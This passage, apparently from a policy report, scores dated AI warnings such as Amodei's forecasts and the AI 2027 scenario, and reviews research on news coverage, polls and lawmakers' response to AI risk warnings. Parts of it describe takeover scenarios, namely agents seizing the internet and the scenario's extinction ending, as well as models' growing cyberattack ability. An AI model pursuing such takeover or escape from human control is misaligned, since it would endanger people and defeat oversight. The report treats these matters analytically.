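American unemployment was 4.3% in mid-2026, so the fastest version of the forecast was wrong. The evidence on young workers is more worrying. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. That gap is large but well short of half, and AI may not explain all of it. Canada's national statistics agency reported that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

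A range as wide as one to five years protects the forecaster, because four-fifths of it can pass without showing whether the forecast is right. So far, the predicted direction looks right for young people in some occupations, but the change has not come close to the predicted scale.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In the story, by March 2027 a company has an AI that can do the work of its best programmers. The AI then speeds up research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of that year, and one of the story's two endings is human extinction.

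AI 2027 presents its scenario as one plausible path, though people often treat it as a prediction that all the events in it will happen in 2027. Some of its authors expected the main events later. A detailed scenario is also less likely to come true than any single step in it. If ten steps each had a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence would have about a 35% chance.

In early 2026, the authors graded their own forecasts for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, the expert AI programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027. But in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the original date may not be far off. It is too soon to score the scenario's main claims.

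### Results

| Warning | Due | Ability | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: cyber misuse | July 2025 to July 2026 | Shown in April 2026 against weak networks | Real attacks, none on a grand scale | Right about ability |
| Amodei, 2023: biological misuse | July 2025 to July 2026 | Not shown for novices with 2025 models | No known attack | Unconfirmed |
| Blumenthal's version of the biological warning | July 2025 or sooner | Same | No known attack | Failed |
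| Anthropic, 2024: governments must act | April 2026 | Not applicable | No clear cost of delay so far | Partly heeded |
| Schmidt, 2023: election deepfakes | November 2024 | Already present | Little measurable effect | Failed |
| Amodei, 2025: entry-level jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 | Partly present | Gap for some young workers | Open; fastest version failed |
| *AI 2027* | March to December 2027 | Behind schedule in 2025, faster since | Not yet due | Open |

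These seven prominent, dated warnings were not chosen at random, and three come from the same man, so they cannot be used to estimate how often AI warnings in general come true. Famous failures and successes are also easier to remember than the many predictions that nobody checked. A proper estimate would need a complete list of public warnings from some period, with the wording fixed before anyone looked up the outcomes. No such study seems to exist.

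### How accurate forecasters have been

Researchers have run narrower tests, in which they ask groups of people for numerical forecasts and compare them with results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not yet know the outcome of the laboratory trial to predict it. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the others were experts in biosecurity or virology.

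| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, which matters because politicians usually turn to subject experts for warnings. However, the groups were small, and the virologists also greatly overestimated how well people without AI would do. Much of their error came from underestimating how hard laboratory work is for a beginner.

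The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with AI, but the trial doesn't rule out their estimate of how much AI helps. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by about 2.25 (27/12). The trial had only nine successes, so the plausible range for the true figure is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes their estimate.

After they learned the result, their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they would put the probability at 0.7%.

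Forecasts of what AI can do on its own have instead tended to be too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

AISI has also underestimated how quickly models are improving at cyberattacks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then improved faster than that too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over eighteen months, task length would grow about 5-fold at the first rate and about 14-fold at the second. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in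 five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its hardest range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

The evidence so far suggests that forecasters set their dates too late for what models can do on a computer and too early for what people can do in the physical world with a model's help. Those who expected the most from AI were more accurate about computer tasks and less accurate about physical ones. A handful of studies can't establish a rule, but the pattern fits how differently Anthropic's cyber and biological warnings turned out. In 2024 the company cited rising test scores as evidence for both. The coding scores were a good guide to hacking, which also happens on a computer, but the science scores were a poor guide to laboratory work.

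### Warnings still open

Several dated claims come due over the next few years:

- **31 December 2026:** The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits by this date. Like Anthropic's eighteen months, this is a deadline for action.
- **March to September 2027:** Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.
- **June 2027 to June 2028:** Amodei's estimate for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".
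- **2030:** The median forecast of Parry and her co-authors' respondents that 11% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the laboratory trial that year. For a repeat with 2026 models they expected 7%.

The swarm forecast will be the hardest to score because it predicts that agents will be able to take over the internet, and nobody can safely test that ability. AISI's ranges simulate only single networks. If September 2027 passes without a takeover, agents might have the ability but not have used it, the companies' slower pace might have kept agents from gaining it, or the forecast might have been wrong.

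Amodei could reduce the ambiguity by saying now what would count as a partial success or a failure. One possible yardstick is the Conficker worm, which infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards. The warning would look largely right if agents acting without orders built a lasting network of hijacked computers on that scale, even if most of the internet were untouched. It would look wrong if the best models of September 2027, with their safeguards off, still couldn't keep control of several well-defended test networks at once while people tried to force them out.

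## How urgent warnings reach and affect the public and lawmakers

Most people hear warnings about AI through the news, so journalists largely decide which warnings reach the public and in what form. Before ChatGPT, most coverage was favourable. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022. It found that business people and scientists were prominent voices and that articles mostly discussed progress and economic effects.

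In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek et al. (2026) analysed 208 articles from three leading American newspapers in the year before the generative AI boom. The articles were generally cautious, but they were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers.

### How often the news presents AI as a danger

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles published on 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. A program labelled the 49,120 sentences about AI with "frames", which describe standard situations, such as a warning or a risk, and the people and things involved. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other frames. Frames for statements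 and leadership also became more common, probably because journalists quoted more experts, executives and politicians.

Two people then coded 400 of the danger-related sentences by hand, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific misuse such as fraud, but sentences about vague threats also roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sentences coded.

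The amount of coverage changed far more than its tone. The sites published about 132 of these articles a month before ChatGPT's launch and 842 a month afterwards, and the number with danger-related language rose from about 50 a month to 377. If the tone had not changed, that number would still have risen to 317. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the extinction statement. It also can't separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

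Existential risk was a small part of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The OpenAI model GPT-4o sorted the articles and found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them. Half of those (50.6%) mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, while 7.24% mentioned existential risks, or about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the whole collection. The figures are approximate because GPT-4o put about 15% of a test sample in a clearly wrong category and the researchers couldn't collect most articles behind paywalls.

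*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, used a broader category that covered every kind of safety failure or technical limitation. This category appeared in 20% of the American articles that reported negative effects, a much larger figure than the narrower category gives. Within it, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots, and right-leaning ones about extinction or loss of control.

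These studies measure how threatening the coverage was but not how urgent, because none coded how soon the danger was supposed to arrive. The largest counts also stop in October 2024, before the most dramatic attention to extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026. The panic began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in an X post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

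The public may understand such numbers differently from researchers. According to Axios, researchers may use 10% to express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To most other people, it sounds like an aircraft maker's head of safety saying its next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

### The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into causal steps and questions each one. For example, critics blame extinction warnings for hype and investment in AI, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings. The paper accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation while advocating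 self-regulation could distract from present harms, but it doubts that extinction warnings made those executives prominent.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people:

- Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
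- Study 2, on 21 May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, on 13 June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

Each participant saw either no headlines or one of three sets of five headlines, each with a short opening text. One set was about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

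The table shows the average effect, in points, of the existential headlines, with the P value in brackets. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | Not measured | +0.25 (0.01) |
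| Same (1–10) | Not measured | Not measured | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | Not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Same (1–10) | Not measured | Not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only fall was 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. The unadjusted P value in Study 3 implies a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 points for the change in the same rating. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

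Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The question's ten-year limit favoured that answer, since someone who expected a catastrophe in twenty years could still rate one unlikely within ten.

The experiments also measured opinions immediately after a single reading, among volunteers from a survey website. Years of alarming coverage could have a different effect. More importantly, people can become more worried about two risks at once, but time a committee spends on extinction is no longer available for issues such as hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

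Grants from 2023 are some evidence that funding for work on AI's present harms did not fall amid the extinction warnings. In August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Ford's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. In November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to work focused on present harms. These funders might have committed more or less money without the extinction warnings.

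The evidence is mixed on whether warnings of catastrophe draw governments' attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. But three of the four sessions on risk at the Bletchley Park summit were about catastrophic dangers, and Britain's AI institute later stopped working on bias. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on hiring software and left those on the most capable models in force. EU legislators gave unfinished standards and competitiveness as their reasons, so although the delay looks like what critics feared, it is weak evidence that fear of extinction was the cause.

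### What people tell pollsters

Agreeing that AI is dangerous, wanting rules and caring enough to vote on the issue are different things. Three 2026 polls used very different wording about the danger. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern, while a Politico poll reported by Giella covered the level of risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument that covered likelihood and priority.

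| What respondents said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, in Giella | About two in three |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, in Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of their two top issues | Same survey | 6% |

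Someone who puts the risk at 5% could sincerely give the first two answers and reject the third. The Argument's survey also came before September's panic, which may explain some of the difference. News reports can blur these distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appears to describe the Politico poll. If so, the word "fear" overstates the respondents' answers, since they only had to see a moderate risk to be counted.

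Believing that AI is likely to cause extinction seems to have had very little effect on voters' priorities. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI among their top two issues. About 2% thought it likely and did list AI. They were roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who listed AI. This doesn't mean the rest don't care about AI, because someone can care about it and still put the cost of living and health care first.

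Support for rules is much broader. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey that offered a choice between two priorities for the government:

- Keep safety and data security rules for AI in place, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (80%).
- Develop AI capabilities as quickly as possible, "even if it means reducing rules" (9%).

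The other 11% were unsure. The rules were chosen by 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents. The result is more convincing because the question named a cost instead of simply asking whether rules are good. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so a person worried only about leaked medical records would probably have chosen the same answer as one worried about extinction. The survey didn't ask which rules people wanted. When it asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts and 48% chose the government.

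In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both the rules and a US lead in AI. The Trump administration, in its arguments about China, treated these two goals as contradictory.

Later polls found similar support for regulation. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In October, an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. People had little confidence in either party to manage it, and voters who trust neither party on AI have no obvious way to express their concern through their vote.

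How people say they want to slow AI depends on the options a poll offers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven". The institute campaigns for such a pause, and its wording included a reassuring condition that perhaps nobody knows how to meet. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Public opinion may have been much the same in both polls.

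Trends in public opinion about AI don't closely follow the best-known warnings. According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 2023 letters therefore had no obvious lasting effect on this group. Personal experience of AI and worries about jobs could explain the later rise.

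Concern about AI ending humanity has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. More news coverage is probably not the whole explanation, since right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones in the articles from 2022 to 2024 (9.1% against 6.8%). Political leaders may matter more. The best-known bill against superintelligence comes from Bernie Sanders, while President Trump has praised the industry for policing itself.

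Concern about AI influenced votes where the issue was local and concrete. Giella reports that voters helped pass 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres in the November 2026 elections. Those campaigns also drew on anger about electricity and water, so the results are poor evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

### Whether lawmakers discount urgent appeals

Seifert argues in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency* that warning officials more urgently usually achieves nothing. Officials constantly meet advocates for dozens of causes, each with experts and a forecast of catastrophe unless governments act within a few years. They can't easily distinguish these causes, so they rely on a handful of close advisers and perhaps a few dozen colleagues. Teams that changed course for every outsider would soon fall apart. Seifert thinks most teams change course only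 after a severe shock, and that advocates do better by spending time learning what an official needs and then helping with next week's task.

Seifert argues this from experience, without interviews or data. The nearest experimental test is *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy, and tracked who engaged with the material. Messages built around a story did about as well as messages with expert information. This suggests that lawmakers will at least open a link from outsiders, and that expertise has no special advantage in getting them to do so. The experiment didn't compare urgent messages with calm ones, and opening a link doesn't show that a message changed a legislator's vote.

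Several events since 2023 fit Seifert's account. Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order after speaking with three men he knew, and the order existed because Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked officials and banks. Andy Burnham's strongest warning relied on a letter from the British government's own testing institute. But Seifert's theory is hard to refute with cases like these, because it allows for change through both trusted insiders and shocks, which together cover most of the ways governments change their minds.

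In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI, led by a very small team, persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to support AI safety measures publicly, using the risk of extinction as its main argument. Lawmakers evidently don't dismiss every urgent appeal from outside groups. However, a backbencher risks little by expressing support, and the government still declined to back a ban on superintelligence, so urgent appeals may win lawmakers' sympathy more easily than parliamentary time.

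### Whether urgent language motivates, tires or discredits

Researchers have tested urgent language more thoroughly on climate change than on AI. In *Upping the ante?* (2021), Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart compared news posts that used the terms "climate emergency", "climate crisis" and "climate change". The choice of term didn't alter people's engagement with the issue, but "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible than "climate change" did. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested five terms on 5,137 Americans in 2024 and found that "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" worked no better than the familiar "climate change" and "global warming".

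Alarming content can have more effect than an alarming label. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A text designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most. But none of the 11 interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less. Fear seems better at getting people to share a warning than to do something that takes effort.

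In a 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a research group, 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and reported how willing they were to act. Willingness was lowest for extinction, which scored 14 on an index where job losses scored 58 and environmental harms 100. Anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act, and harms that were already happening motivated people more than distant ones. In a Dutch experiment with 658 people, an alarmist article about generative AI lowered readers' trust in journalism but didn't make them more uncertain.

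The climate results apply only partly to AI. People have heard about climate change for decades and many have firm opinions, so a new label can do little to change them. Just five headlines had an effect in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which suggests that opinions about AI may be easier to change. But many AI warnings come from companies that sell the technology, which gives people a reason to doubt them that doesn't apply to most climate scientists.

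None of these experiments tested how people react when a warning's deadline passes, which is when a speaker is most likely to lose credibility. They also can't show whether urgency tires people, because fatigue comes from repetition and each participant took part only briefly. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to send the same people warnings over several months, some with dates and some without, and ask them repeatedly what they believed and whether they had acted.
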